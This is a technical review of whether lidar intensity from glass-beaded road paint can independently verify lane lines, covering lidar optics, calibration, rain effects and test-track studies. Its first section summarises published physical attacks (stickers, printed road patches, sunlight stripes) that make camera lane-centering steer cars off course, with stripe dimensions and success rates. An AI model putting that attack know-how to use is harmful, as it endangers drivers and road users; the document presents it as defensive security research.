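# Lidar intensity as independent evidence of painted lane markings

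## Painted lines, road-surface attacks and the case for a second sensor

Lane markings are lines of paint or plastic that separate traffic lanes. Many cars now follow them using automated lane centering, a driver-assistance feature that steers the car along the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. The feature usually finds the lane with a forward-facing camera. A camera records only the brightness and colour of the road, so something that looks like paint can pass for paint. Security researchers have used small stickers, printed patches and stripes of sunlight to make these systems steer out of their lanes, sometimes in a real car but more often in simulation.

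Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, might catch these errors. Road paint contains glass beads that reflect light back towards its source, and lidar also measures how much of its light returns. A white sticker may not reflect light this way. Whether the difference is reliable enough to confirm or reject a line depends on the paint, the sensor and the attack.

### From camera image to steering

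In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe the usual design of a lane-centering system. Software crops each camera frame to the stretch of road that contains the lane lines and passes the crop to a neural network. The network outputs points that probably lie on a lane line, and another routine fits a smooth curve to them. A controller then plots a desired path, typically midway between the left and right curves, and computes the steering angle that keeps the car on it.

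The car turns its wheels towards that angle at a limited rate, which on the vehicles in that study was 0.25° per control step of 10 milliseconds. One bad frame therefore has almost no effect, because at 45 mph (72 km/h) even an extreme steering command moves the car at most 0.3 mm sideways before the next frame arrives. An attack has to keep working over successive frames while the car drifts and its view of the road shifts.

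*WIP*, a 2022 work-in-progress paper by Sato and Chen, sorts lane-detection networks into four families by how they represent a line. Segmentation networks label every pixel as line or background, and Tesla's Model S used one. Row-wise networks pick the most likely position in each row of the image. Curve-fitting networks output the parameters of a curve, which takes little enough computation for OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance package, to run on a device like a smartphone. Anchor-based networks start from straight candidate lines and shift them sideways to fit.

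Lane detectors can fail without an attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added ordinary shadows, reflections and tyre marks to simulated roads. The detectors' F1 scores fell by 10.49% on average. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported lines that are real with the share of real lines that are reported. Shadows reduced accuracy the most.

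### What a lidar records, and why road paint shows up

A lidar fires short pulses of near-infrared light, just beyond visible red, and times each reflection. The delay gives the distance, which combines with the beam's direction to give a position in three dimensions. One beam sweeping across the road produces a row of these points, called a scan line.

A lidar sensor reports each position with an intensity, a number for the strength of the returned pulse. The sensor's software has often rescaled this number. It also varies with distance, angle and the individual sensor, as the lidar range equation describes. Correcting it for distance and sensor response yields calibrated reflectivity, which describes the surface. Positions alone are of little use for detecting lane markings because paint lies almost flush with the asphalt, but intensity can make a line stand out.

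Painted markings stand out in lidar intensity because of the glass beads in them. Road crews drop small glass spheres onto fresh paint, where they sink partway in and stick. Light bends as it enters a bead, focuses near the back, reflects off the paint there and bends again on its way out, so much of it returns roughly the way it came. This is called retroreflection. Bare asphalt scatters light in all directions and returns only a little of it to the source. The beads make markings easier to see at night because the driver's eyes are close to the headlights, and road engineers grade markings by their retroreflectivity (R_L), measured under headlight geometry in mcd/m²/lx. The same effect strengthens a lidar's return because its laser and detector sit side by side. But lidar works in the near-infrared, so R_L and lidar intensity are related but not the same.

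### Adding a line

A road-surface attack is a deliberate change to the look of the road that makes a lane detector report a false lane. The most direct way is to add a line. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes doing this to a Tesla with stickers. The team first tried to make the car stop detecting a real line, but succeeded only with patches that a driver would almost certainly notice. Because the detector was good at picking out faint and broken lines, the team then added faint, broken lines to the road.

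*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller account. The team tested a Model S running 2018 software. They located the lane detector's input camera image and output lane image, then used a search algorithm to vary the length, width, position and brightness of an artificial stripe. The algorithm maximised the ratio of the false lane's visibility in the output to the stripe's visibility in the input. One of the best stripes was 1 cm wide, 92 cm long and only 12 steps brighter than the road on a scale of 0 to 255.

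The team then laid white stickers on real ground. The stickers led a car that was steering itself at more than 40 km/h 5.1 metres off course at a crossroads and into the oncoming lane. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the steering decision was based only on the camera's lane detection.

Tesla replied, in a response printed by Tencent Keen Security Lab, that this is "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time. A better objection is that the crossroads had no lane lines, and Sato and colleagues point out that lane centering is not designed for such places. When they drew a false white line on roads that did have markings, the attack on OpenPilot worked in 2.5% of cases with a 12-metre line and about 54% with a 36-metre line.

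An attacker can also add a line without touching the road. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists phantom lanes projected from drones or digital billboards among the known methods. Jing and colleagues note that projection works only in the dark.

### Bending the real lines with a dirty patch

The Dirty Road Patch of Sato and colleagues is a printed sheet that looks like a road repair. Its pattern of pale stains makes the detector register the real lines as curving away, without adding any new line.

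To design the pattern, the team took one recording of an ordinary drive, converted its frames to a bird's-eye view and pasted the patch onto the road. They ran the lane-centering software on the first frame, used a simple model of the car's motion to work out where it would go, and shifted the later frames to match. An optimiser then adjusted the stains, and the cycle repeated. The team used the slope of the desired path as the target instead of the steering angle, because the controller's calculations do not allow the optimiser to trace a change in steering back to individual pixels. The optimiser pushed the sum of the slopes, Σ_t Σ_d ∇ρ_t(d), up or down to bend the path to one side or the other, where ρ_t(d) is the path at point d in frame t. A penalty with weight λ kept the stains faint.

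They also imposed rules to keep the patch inconspicuous, so a driver sees correct lane lines and what looks like dirt. The stains had to be grey and dimmer than the real lines. In the main tests, at least half of the patch stayed plain. Where the patch covered a real line, the team reprinted that line in the same place. Dropping this last rule would have made the attack easier, but a patch that hid lane markings would soon bring out a road crew.

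The main test used 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. The attack tried to steer the car left and right in each clip, making 80 scenarios. It succeeded if it pushed the car 0.735 m sideways on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, which the team took as a driver's average reaction time. With the faintest stains, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, after 0.903 seconds on average. With either of two stronger settings, it succeeded in all of them, in slightly less time.

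The team added the full-size patch to the footage digitally and never placed one on a road. Their physical test used a paper road at 1:12 scale, where the printed patch produced a steering command of 24.5° against a planned 23.4°. To test the effect on a real car, they fed the false lane output into the software of a Toyota Camry, which hit cardboard obstacles in all ten runs.

The Camry's lane departure warning stayed silent throughout the runs. It took its lane lines from the same detector that the attack had corrupted, so it was not an independent second check.

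These results are for one detector, released in December 2019. Sato and Chen later tested the patch and a drawn white line on one detector from each family, in 40 highway scenarios. They also counted how often each detector strayed as far from the human driver's course without an attack.

| Detector (family) | Strayed without attack | Patch succeeded | Drawn line succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 20% | 78% | 90% |
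| SCNN (segmentation) | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 5% | 48% | 30% |

The no-attack column makes the other results somewhat less impressive, because a detector that wanders in a quarter of normal drives is already unreliable without an attack. Still, a plain white line, which needs no knowledge of the software, beat the optimised patch on two of the four detectors. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a longer version of the study, suggests that anchor-based detectors are prone to this because they start from straight lines.

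Driving software has changed since 2020. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied OpenPilot 0.9.7, which plans the car's path directly from camera images. They injected the errors a patch would cause rather than testing an actual patch, and found sideways attacks hard to counter even with standard safety features switched on. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports patches that attack newer end-to-end planners like this. On one recorded drive, the patches caused collisions under all four models tested, but never drove a car off the road or into the wrong lane. The 2020 success rates therefore do not apply to current cars, but these cars still depend on the camera.

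### Stripes of sunlight

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes an attack that leaves nothing on the road. A canopy on private land beside the street casts a shadow, and light through two slits in the canopy forms two bright stripes, called negative shadows. Three recent detectors detected these stripes as lane lines when the stripes were about as wide as real markings, more than 10 metres long and nearly parallel to the lane.

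In simulation with OpenPilot 0.9.5, a single stripe never caused an accident, because the software fell back on the kerb or the remaining real line. Two parallel stripes formed a complete false lane, and the car followed it. With 35-metre stripes, the attack succeeded in 93% of runs on average. In a closed-area test with real stripes, a Honda Civic also left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. That test used one controlled set-up with painted lines only 1.6 metres apart, less than half the width of a standard highway lane.

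### What would count as independent evidence

Camera-side defences give only partial protection. Sato and colleagues tried five ways of filtering the image, but the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time at every setting that left normal driving intact. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports better results from a controller that accounts for the network's uncertainty, which cut the patch's sideways push by 55% to 91% in simulation. Against the sunlight stripes, tracking lines over several frames blocked 58.5% to 68% of the false lines.

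The other option is to use a different sensor. Sato and colleagues proposed lidar, on the grounds that it can register the small differences in laser reflection between paint and road. They set it aside without testing it because a lidar for automated driving typically cost at least $4,000, and they thought comparison with a detailed stored map was more practical. That price came from a 2018 news report, so the cost argument may not hold for cars on sale now. Jing and colleagues also recommended adding lidar or radar without testing either, and the sunlight study left sensor fusion to future work.

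A second sensor is not automatically independent of the first. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) examined systems that combine the two sensors to detect objects. Some of them stopped crude lidar forgeries more than 99% of the time, but a forgery tailored to the combination succeeded. Disagreement between the sensors can also mislead. In an example from *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), lidar detects an obstacle at night that the camera misses, and a simple consistency rule would discard the correct lidar reading.

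A second sensor supplies independent evidence of a lane line only if it does not fail from the same cause as the camera and its reading differs between a true line and a false one. The Camry's lane departure warning does not meet the first requirement. Lidar positions without intensity do not meet the second, because a painted line and a thin sticker are both flat, so the reading is equally probable with either and does not change the odds between them.

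Lidar intensity may provide independent evidence of painted lines because the sensor supplies its own light and the reflective beads in real paint give it a property that a camera does not measure. A cross-check would compute the lane separately from each sensor and compare the results. It could expose a marking that the camera takes for a lane line but that lidar intensity does not show as one. In the Dirty Road Patch attack, the lines are genuine or reprinted and only their reported course is false, so the cross-check would need to detect a difference in course instead. An attacker could also buy reflective material and forge a line that appears in both the camera image and the lidar intensity, which would defeat the comparison even if both sensors worked correctly.

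## What optics predicts about the lidar return from a painted line

A lidar can confirm a painted line only if the paint returns clearly more laser light than the asphalt beside it and enough pulses land on the paint to trace a line. Optics gives a rough estimate of how bright the paint should be, and the number of pulses follows from geometry.

### The range equation

The lidar range equation relates the light that comes back to the light that went out. Kashani, Olsen and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing*, give it in this form:

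P_r = P_t · D_r² · η_sys · η_atm · σ / (4π · R⁴ · β_t²)

P_r is the power that reaches the detector, P_t is the power of the outgoing pulse and D_r is the diameter of the opening that collects the returning light. R is the distance to the target, and β_t is the angular width of the beam in radians. The two η terms are the fractions of light that survive the sensor's own optics (η_sys) and the air (η_atm). Everything about the surface goes into σ, the target cross-section:

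σ = (4π / Ω) · ρ · A

Here ρ is the surface's reflectance at the laser's wavelength, A is the area the beam lights up, and Ω is the solid angle, or cone of directions, into which the surface scatters the light. Retroreflective surfaces return light in a narrow cone, which makes Ω small and σ large.

The R⁴ is there because light spreads on the way out and again on the way back. But a road is wider than the beam, so the lit area grows with R² and cancels half of that loss. For a matt surface, one that looks equally bright from every direction, the equation reduces to:

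P_r = P_t · D_r² · η_sys · η_atm · ρ · cos α / (4R²)

The angle α is between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. In *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning*, Schwab and Kolbe (2026) turned a panel of known reflectance in front of a Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar common on research cars, and confirmed in the laboratory that the readings fell with the cosine of α.

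For a sensor at height h above a flat road, cos α = h/R, so the raw return falls with the cube of the distance R. Going from 10 m to 30 m cuts it 27-fold. Spreading accounts for a factor of nine and the shallower angle for a factor of three. If the sensor is 1.8 m above the road, the beam meets the surface at about 10° at 10 m and 3.4° at 30 m.

Paint and asphalt at the same distance lose the same share of light, so the ratio between their returns is the same at any distance. A fixed brightness threshold does not work because, under this model, paint 30 m away returns less light than bare asphalt 10 m away unless the paint is more than 27 times as reflective.

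### Rough roads return more than a matt plane would

Real asphalt is a poor match for a smooth matt plane. Sørensen (2011), in *Performance of road markings and road surfaces*, a textbook for Nordic road engineers, gives a different model for a surface lit by headlamps:

R_L = 1000 · ρ · G · T / π

G is a factor for the geometry of the lamp and eye, and T is a factor for surface texture. T is large because light skimming a rough surface hits the sides of stones that face the lamp, and these reflect a lot of light back.

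The standard R_L measurement lights the road at only 1.24° above the surface, where a perfectly white, smooth, matt plane would have an R_L of about 7 mcd/m²/lx (1000 × sin 1.24° / π). Sørensen gives 10 to 30 mcd/m²/lx for real road surfaces, even though they are mostly dark grey.

He also reports that T changes little with the angle of the light over the range that matters for headlamps. If that also holds at the slightly steeper angles of a roof-mounted lidar, the cosine drops out of the range equation and the return falls with the square of the distance. From 10 m to 30 m, the return would fall nine-fold instead of 27-fold. The loss on a given road is probably somewhere between the two.

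*LR-SGS* (2026), a method for reconstructing driving scenes from sensor data, recovers reflectance by multiplying intensity by R² and dividing it by cos α. This correction is right for a matt wall, but on rough asphalt it could make the road at 30 m look up to three times as reflective as the same road at 10 m.

### Through a glass bead and back

Refractive index measures how much a material slows light, and therefore how sharply light bends on entering it. According to *Glass Beads*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, most road beads in the United States have an index of 1.50 because they are made from recycled windowpanes.

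Light from a distant car reaches such a bead almost parallel to the road. A ray that strikes the front of the bead half a radius above its centre meets the glass at 30° to the perpendicular, bends to about 19.5°, and reaches the back only 0.16 of a radius above the centre. Rays that enter higher or lower land close by, so the exposed front of the bead concentrates its light on a small patch at the back.

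Paint covers that patch and scatters the light, and the bead gathers some of it into a beam back towards the source. Vedam and Stoudt calculate in *Retroreflection from spherical glass beads in highway pavement markings* that most of the returned light comes from this scattering, so the return still depends on the colour and condition of the paint behind the bead. Sørensen describes the effect as a multiplier on the paint's reflectance. For a bead with a refractive index of 1.55, the multiplier is about nine and the returned beam spreads roughly 10° to either side.

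An amplification factor of nine is modest. Road signs use reflective sheeting that holds its beads under better optical conditions, and Sørensen notes that this sheeting amplifies light much more, in a narrower beam.

The same ray geometry shows how deep a bead should sit in the paint. In a bead with a refractive index of 1.50, horizontal rays reach the back no higher than 0.2 of a radius above the centre, or 60% of the way up the bead. Paint that stops lower lets some light escape through bare glass, while paint that comes higher covers part of the front where light should enter. Vedam and Stoudt's fuller calculation puts the best depth at 59% of the diameter.

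Road crews do not always reach this depth. *Multi-Scale Quality Evaluation of Road Markings from Glass Bead Distribution* gives 50% to 60% as the ideal and attributes deviations to temperature and humidity, which change how the marking material sets, and to the crew and the precision of their machine, which affect how the beads fall. Two lines made from the same materials can therefore differ in brightness from the day they are applied.

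A bead with a higher refractive index focuses light closer to its centre. For rays near the middle of the bead, the focus is n / (2(n − 1)) radii from the centre, where n is the index of the glass divided by the index of the surrounding medium. A value of 1.0 puts the focus on the back surface. The table gives this distance for four kinds of bead, in air and under water (index 1.33).

| Refractive index | Focus in air (radii from centre) | Focus under water | Typical glass |
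|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 4.41 | Recycled window glass |
| 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.58 | New glass, dearer |
| 1.9 | 1.06 | 1.67 | New glass, dearer and perhaps less durable |
| 2.4 | 0.86 | 1.12 | Special glass for wet roads |

In air, a glass bead with a refractive index of 1.9 focuses light almost exactly on its own back surface. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Correlations between Refractive Index and Retroreflectance of Glass Beads*, calculated that the dry return peaks near this index. They modelled and measured loose beads, which reflect light at the glass itself, so their figures do not transfer directly to beads in paint. Sloan, Butler and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental Determination of Glass Bead Retroreflectivity for Aircraft Geometries*, set beads in white paint and also found a higher peak with 1.9 beads than with 1.5 beads. However, the 1.9 beads returned a narrower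 beam, so the cheap 1.5 beads may return slightly more light to an observer more than 7° off the line of the light.

### What a film of water does

The table also shows why rain weakens the effect. Water bends light almost as much as glass does, so a ray passing from water into a bead hardly changes direction. The focus of a 1.5 bead moves from half a radius behind the bead to more than three radii behind it, and the light is spread widely when it reaches the paint. Even a 1.9 bead under water focuses worse than a 1.5 bead in dry air. Shin and colleagues found that the wet return keeps rising up to an index of about 2.6, which is beyond the 2.4 of the best beads on the market. When they mixed 2.4 beads into a batch of 1.9 beads, the wet return rose and the dry return fell, so a road agency has to compromise between the two.

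A film of water also reflects much of the light that hits it at a shallow angle. For a beam arriving at 3.4° to the surface, as from a lidar 1.8 m up and 30 m away, the standard reflection formulas for smooth water give a loss of about 69%. That light reflects forward, away from the sensor. The rest must cross the surface again on the way out, so only about a tenth of the light gets through both crossings, even before the loss of focus in the beads.

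Sørensen reports that the R_L of most markings drops to a few units or practically zero when wet. Markings with raised profiles keep some of their return because the light hits their front faces more directly. The bare road also darkens. In *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information*, Certad, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal (2022) report that in rain their lidar could not detect a road covered with a layer of water.

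### Why R_L is only a guide to lidar intensity

The standard measurement of R_L simulates a driver's view of the line, which limits its use for predicting the lidar return. Light arrives at 1.24° above the road, and the instrument measures what returns at 2.29°, the angle of the driver's higher eye position, weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye.

A driver's eyes are higher than the headlamps, so the driver sees more of the dark gaps behind each lit stone or bead, and the surface looks dimmer. Sørensen accounts for this with the factor G = sin ε / sin α, where ε is the angle of the incoming light and α is here the angle of observation, both measured up from the road. G is 0.54 for the driver. A lidar's emitter and receiver nearly coincide, so the two angles are effectively equal and G is 1. This factor makes both paint and asphalt about 1.85 times brighter for the lidar than for the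 driver, so it doesn't change the contrast between them.

High-index beads return the most light straight back towards the source, where a lidar's receiver is. The R_L instrument measures about 1° away from that direction, so R_L may understate the strength of these beads' lidar return.

With those reservations, R_L gives a rough forecast of the lidar return. A perfectly white matt target facing the light squarely would have an R_L of 1000/π, or about 318. Dividing a marking's R_L by 318 and by 0.54 converts it to an approximate percentage of that target, the scale that lidar makers use.

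| Surface | Typical R_L (Sørensen) | Rough lidar reflectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 10–30 | 6–17% |
| Older marking | about 100 | 58% |
| New marking with ordinary beads | up to 400 | up to 230% |

An older marking should return three to ten times as much light as the road around it. Where traffic has worn off all the beads, the remaining paint should still return at least twice as much light as the road, according to Sørensen's figures. These estimates assume that paint reflects near-infrared light as well as it reflects visible light, and that texture and beads behave the same at a lidar's steeper angle. They support little more than the prediction that a dry line should stand out from the road.

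### From raw intensity to calibrated reflectivity

The sensor rescales the P_r of the range equation before reporting it as raw intensity. Kashani and colleagues report that outputs typically range from 0 to 255 or 0 to 65,535, and that some models also boost weak returns or damp strong ones from nearby objects. Manufacturers often do not publish these steps, so a raw value of 40 from one model has no fixed relation to a 40 from another.

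Correcting lidar intensity for distance and angle removes much of the variation but gives only relative values. To get reflectance values that can be compared between sensors, each sensor must also be calibrated on targets of known reflectance.

Several lidar manufacturers now do part of this correction in the sensor. Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity*, for example, describes scaling the signal by distance and sensor sensitivity but mentions no correction for angle. Without one, the corrected value on a perfectly matt road would still fall threefold between 10 m and 30 m.

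Factory calibration also has limits. Velodyne describes the VLP-16's intensity as calibrated and independent of distance, with 0 to 100 representing the percentage reflectivity of a matt target. Schwab and Kolbe tested this on panels of 4.3%, 20%, 53% and 90% reflectance. More reflective panels gave higher readings at distances up to 40 m, but the readings were reasonably steady only within 15 m and scattered more widely beyond 30 m. Sensors of the same model also disagreed. On one painted wall, the front-centre unit's readings rose from 13 to 100 as the distance fell from 52.5 m to 5.3 m, while the units to its left and right showed no strong trend.

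Even an imperfect correction of intensity can improve lane-marking detection. Certad and colleagues ran one lane-marking algorithm on the same Ouster recordings, once with raw intensity and once with calibrated reflectivity. The F1 score rose from 91.7% with raw intensity to 95.5% with reflectivity. Most of the gain came from precision, the share of reported marking points that were real, which rose from 91.7% to 97.0%. Uncorrected intensity apparently led the algorithm to accept more false markings. The algorithm set a separate threshold for each beam because beams within one sensor can differ in calibration.

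Retroreflectors can exceed the 100% maximum of a scale based on matt targets. Hesai's *Reflectivity*, a guide from another lidar maker, puts reflective signs above 300% and says they often reach the sensor's upper measurement limit. Ouster's scale is proportional to reflectivity from 0 to 100 and reserves 101 to 255 for retroreflectors. This upper range is logarithmic, with about 16 steps for each doubling, and 255 stands for a target 864 times as strong as a perfect matt one. A new marking at 230% would read roughly 120, just inside the retroreflector range.

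Very strong returns also cause errors. Kashani and colleagues describe saturation, in which a bright object close to the sensor overloads the detector and cuts off the peak of the pulse. The intensity then no longer measures how bright the object is, and the sensor may report the object as nearer than it is. They also describe blooming, which affects bright objects far away, where the beam has widened. When the edge of the beam hits the bright object, the sensor assigns a high intensity to the surface next to it, so the object looks larger than it is.

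### White to a camera, unknown to a laser

The reflectance ρ in the range equation applies at the laser's wavelength, which is 903 nm for the VLP-16. Human eyes and ordinary colour images cover roughly 400 to 700 nm. Paint looks white because it reflects blue, green and red light about equally, which does not determine its reflectance at 903 nm. Two coatings that match in a photograph can therefore return different amounts of laser light, and a dark coating could in principle return more than a pale one.

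Methods that combine camera and lidar data have to allow for surfaces whose lidar reflectance does not match their visible colour. *InvRGB+L* (2025), which reconstructs street scenes from both kinds of data, gives surfaces a lidar reflectance separate from their visible colour.

White road markings evidently stay bright in the near-infrared, since lidars pick them out. An example in *Objective, Absolute and Hue-aware Metrics for Intrinsic Image Decomposition on Real-World Scenes* (2025) shows a white line in a scene's lidar intensity, while the shadows on the ground disappear because the laser supplies its own light. But you can't tell from a photograph how bright a particular paint, tape or sticker is at the laser's wavelength; that has to be measured.

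### How many points land on a line

A lidar can't detect even a bright line if its pulses miss it. Suppose a lidar sits 1.8 m above a flat road and its beams are 0.4° apart vertically. The beam that reaches the road 30 m ahead points 3.43° below the horizon. The next beam up lands at 34.0 m and the next one down at 26.9 m, so the scan lines are about 3.5 m apart. The gap is roughly d² · Δ / h, where d is the distance ahead, Δ is the angle between beams in radians, and h is the lidar's height, so it grows with the square of the distance.

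Sørensen lists lane lines in Finland and Sweden as dashes 3 m long with 9 m gaps. With scan lines 3.5 m apart, such a dash falls entirely between two of them about one time in seven. When a scan line does cross a dash 12 cm wide, one point hits the paint, and occasionally two, because at a horizontal spacing of 0.2° neighbouring points are 10.5 cm apart at this distance.

At 30 m, a 3 m dash usually returns a single bright point, which does not show which way the line runs. The same dash returns about 25 points at 10 m.

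These numbers are realistic. Ouster's datasheet for its OS1 sensor lists a 45° vertical field of view and at most 128 beams, which would be about 0.35° apart if evenly spaced. At its finest setting, the sensor takes 2,048 readings per turn, or one every 0.18°.

The shallow angle also stretches each pulse's spot of light along the road. At 30 m the spot is about 17 times as long as it is wide. This matters little in the middle of a line that runs the same way, but at the end of a dash one pulse can cover both paint and asphalt and return an intensity between those of the two surfaces.

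With beams 0.1° apart, the scan lines at 30 m are 0.9 m apart. Three or four of them cross a 3 m dash, which is enough to estimate its direction roughly. But covering the same field of view takes four times as many beams, and each scan line still puts only about one point on the paint unless the horizontal spacing shrinks too.

Combining successive scans puts more scan lines on each painted dash. At 100 km/h, a car whose lidar turns ten times a second moves 2.8 m between scans, so the scan lines fall on new parts of the road each time. Scan lines are also closer together near the car, so more of them cross the dash as the car approaches. With beams 0.4° apart, about nine scan lines in total cross a 3 m dash as its distance shrinks from 30 m to 15 m.

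Certad and colleagues worked from single scans. On the motorway, their algorithm discarded the points on the dashed centre line because there were fewer than the ten it needed to accept a line. The geometry of a single scan leaves few points on a distant dash at any speed, though they attributed the sparsity to the car's speed. They were adding tracking over time to fix the problem.

Accumulating scans requires knowing accurately how the car moved between them. A heading error of a quarter of a degree shifts a point 30 m ahead by 13 cm, which is more than the width of the line. When Schwab and Kolbe aligned scans from separate drives with a precise survey of the same streets, the average mismatch was 0.19 m. Scaffolding and parked cars that had come or gone caused some of that mismatch, and scans a tenth of a second apart should align better, but the margin for error is small.

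The combined scans also mix intensities from different distances. Under the matt-road model, a point recorded at 30 m has about an eighth of the raw intensity of one recorded at 15 m, so the software has to correct the values before it merges them.

Accumulating scan lines also takes time. The car in this example needs about half a second to go from one scan line on the dash to nine, and the Dirty Road Patch pushed cars out of their lane in only about 0.9 seconds on average. A cross-check that requires a dense picture of the line may therefore leave the car little time to respond.

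## Controlled tests of marking materials in dry, wet and rainy conditions

In theory, better glass beads should make a line brighter to a lidar, and a film of water should remove most of that brightness. Researchers and marking manufacturers have tested both predictions on test tracks, in a wind tunnel and on selected stretches of motorway. On dry roads, the lidar return rises with bead quality, though sometimes by much less than R_L. On wet roads, a line that was several times as bright as the road when dry can almost disappear.

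### Standard and premium beads on a dry track

*Effect of road marking materials on LiDAR response* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared two broken white lines on a proving ground at St. Valentin in Austria. Each had three stripes, 6 m long and 12 cm wide. The right line was flat and had ordinary beads with a refractive index of 1.5. The left line was structured, meaning its material formed irregular lumps up to 4 mm high, and had premium beads with an index of 1.6 to 1.7. The flat line had an R_L of 201 mcd/m²/lx, and the structured line had an R_L of 749 mcd/m²/lx.

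A car drove between the lines 25 times at 30 to 60 km/h, always on a dry road. It carried a 128-beam, 950 nm lidar 1.8 m above the ground. The sensor's software reported intensity from 0 to 255, which the team rescaled to 0 to 1. An algorithm located the two lines and kept only points above an intensity threshold. The table gives the medians.

| Distance | Intensity, standard | Intensity, premium | Points, standard | Points, premium |
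|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.37 | 70 | 80 |
| 0–15 m | 0.25 | 0.38 | 30 | 31 |
| 15–30 m | 0.21 | 0.36 | 33 | 43 |
| 30–45 m | 0.16 | 0.33 | 6 | 9 |

The team calculated that the standard line lost 34% of its intensity between the nearest and farthest distance bands, and the premium line lost 14%. Both losses are small, evidently because the software had already corrected for distance. The middle of the farthest band is five times as far away as the middle of the nearest, so the raw return should have fallen at least 25-fold.

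The premium line also produced more points beyond 15 m, which puzzled the team because an earlier test had found fewer points on structured lines. The lidar in that test was only 0.6 m above the ground, and the team suggests that the lumps may have hidden some of the beads from it.

The premium line gave the stronger lidar return, although it would look duller than the standard line to a driver by day. Road engineers measure a marking's brightness in diffuse daylight with a coefficient called Qd, which was 141 for the premium line and 192 for the standard one. This is good evidence that lidar intensity measures something a daytime camera does not.

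Three of the nine authors work for a marking manufacturer. SWARCO, which sells the premium beads, says in *LiDAR*, its article about the test, that their intensity was twice that of the standard beads. The difference was that large only in the farthest band, where it was 98%; overall it was 56%. The article also says the stripes were more than a year old, so the premium line's R_L of over 700 was not measured on fresh paint. The figures above come from the preprint; there is also a peer-reviewed version.

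### Why 3.7 times the R_L gave 1.5 times the intensity

The premium line had 3.7 times the R_L of the standard line but only about 1.5 times the lidar intensity. The sensor's scale probably explains part of this difference. The rough conversion from R_L to lidar reflectivity gives about 117% of a perfect matt target for the standard line and 436% for the premium line. Their measured intensities were only 24% and 37% of the sensor's maximum, so its scale must leave a lot of room for stronger reflectors, and it may compress the upper part. On a scale like Ouster's, which is logarithmic above 100, the two lines would read about 104 and 134, a ratio of only 1.3.

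The threshold probably narrowed the gap too, since it removes dim points and the standard line had more of them. In the farthest band, that line's median was 0.16 and its lower quartile 0.15, so a quarter of its points lay between those values, perhaps just above the cut-off. The median excludes any points below the cut-off.

The shape of the line may matter as much as the sensor. In *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) measured 14 white lines on a German motorway with a different lidar, a 32-beam model working at 905 nm. They defined contrast as (I_m − I_p) / I_p, where I_m and I_p are the mean intensities of the marking and the pavement. A contrast of 3 means that the line is four times as bright as the road.

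On dry flat lines, contrast rose almost in proportion to R_L, and a straight-line fit explained 96% of the variation. On structured lines it rose only about half as fast, and the fit explained 55%. By these fits, a flat line with an R_L of 201 would be 3.7 times as bright as the road, and a structured line with an R_L of 749 would be 7.8 times as bright as the road. The structured line would therefore be only about twice as bright as the flat one, although its R_L is 3.7 times as high. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the motorway data, where the highest R_L for a structured line was 265. A plausible reason for the difference is that R_L is measured at a very shallow angle, where the lumps in a structured line hide the gaps between them, while the beam from a lidar on the roof reaches more of the gaps.

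The Austrian test did not isolate the effect of the beads, because line shape and side of the road varied along with them. Two other studies indicate that beads have a large effect of their own. A later series at the same test centre separated these factors better. SWARCO applied one cold-spray plastic with different beads, and the premium beads gave lidar values 50% to 100% higher than the reference, according to its *Better Visibility with High-Grade Reflective Glass Beads Also Supports LiDAR Systems*. In the laboratory, Deng, Li and colleagues varied the distribution of beads on thermoplastic lines to write a binary code that a lidar can read, as described in *LiDAR-based lane marking encoding using reflectivity variation*.

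### Marking tape

Some lane lines are made of tape, a factory-made plastic strip with beads embedded in its surface. Four of the flat lines that Biermeier and colleagues measured were white tape worn by traffic, with R_L values from 111 to 531. On a dry night, they were 2.5 to 7.7 times as bright to the lidar as the road beside them. Optics predicts roughly the same contrast for an ordinary painted line, so a lidar probably responds similarly to tape and paint.

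The other two flat lines were sprayed plastic with an R_L of about 40, and they were less than 1.2 times as bright as the road. Sørensen's figures suggest that even paint that has lost all its beads should be at least twice as bright as the road, which looks too high given these results.

Eckelmann, Trautmann and colleagues tested in Dresden whether software could follow a lane-marking tape made by 3M (*Empirical Evaluation of a Novel Lane Marking Type for Camera and LiDAR*). The tape had an R_L of 352, against 50 for the conventional lines on the same track. A BMW i3 with a 64-beam Ouster lidar on its roof and a camera behind the windscreen drove a lap of the track, which measured about 50 by 70 m. The software corrected the lidar intensity for distance with a linear function, applied a threshold and traced the remaining points.

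The lidar followed the tape up to 31 m ahead and failed in 7.9% of frames, while the camera reached 16 m and failed in 22.7%. Much of the camera's difficulty detecting the line came from tight bends, where the line left its field of view, and from a crash barrier beside the outer lane. The tape's black edge, which should help a camera on pale concrete, made no difference on this dark surface.

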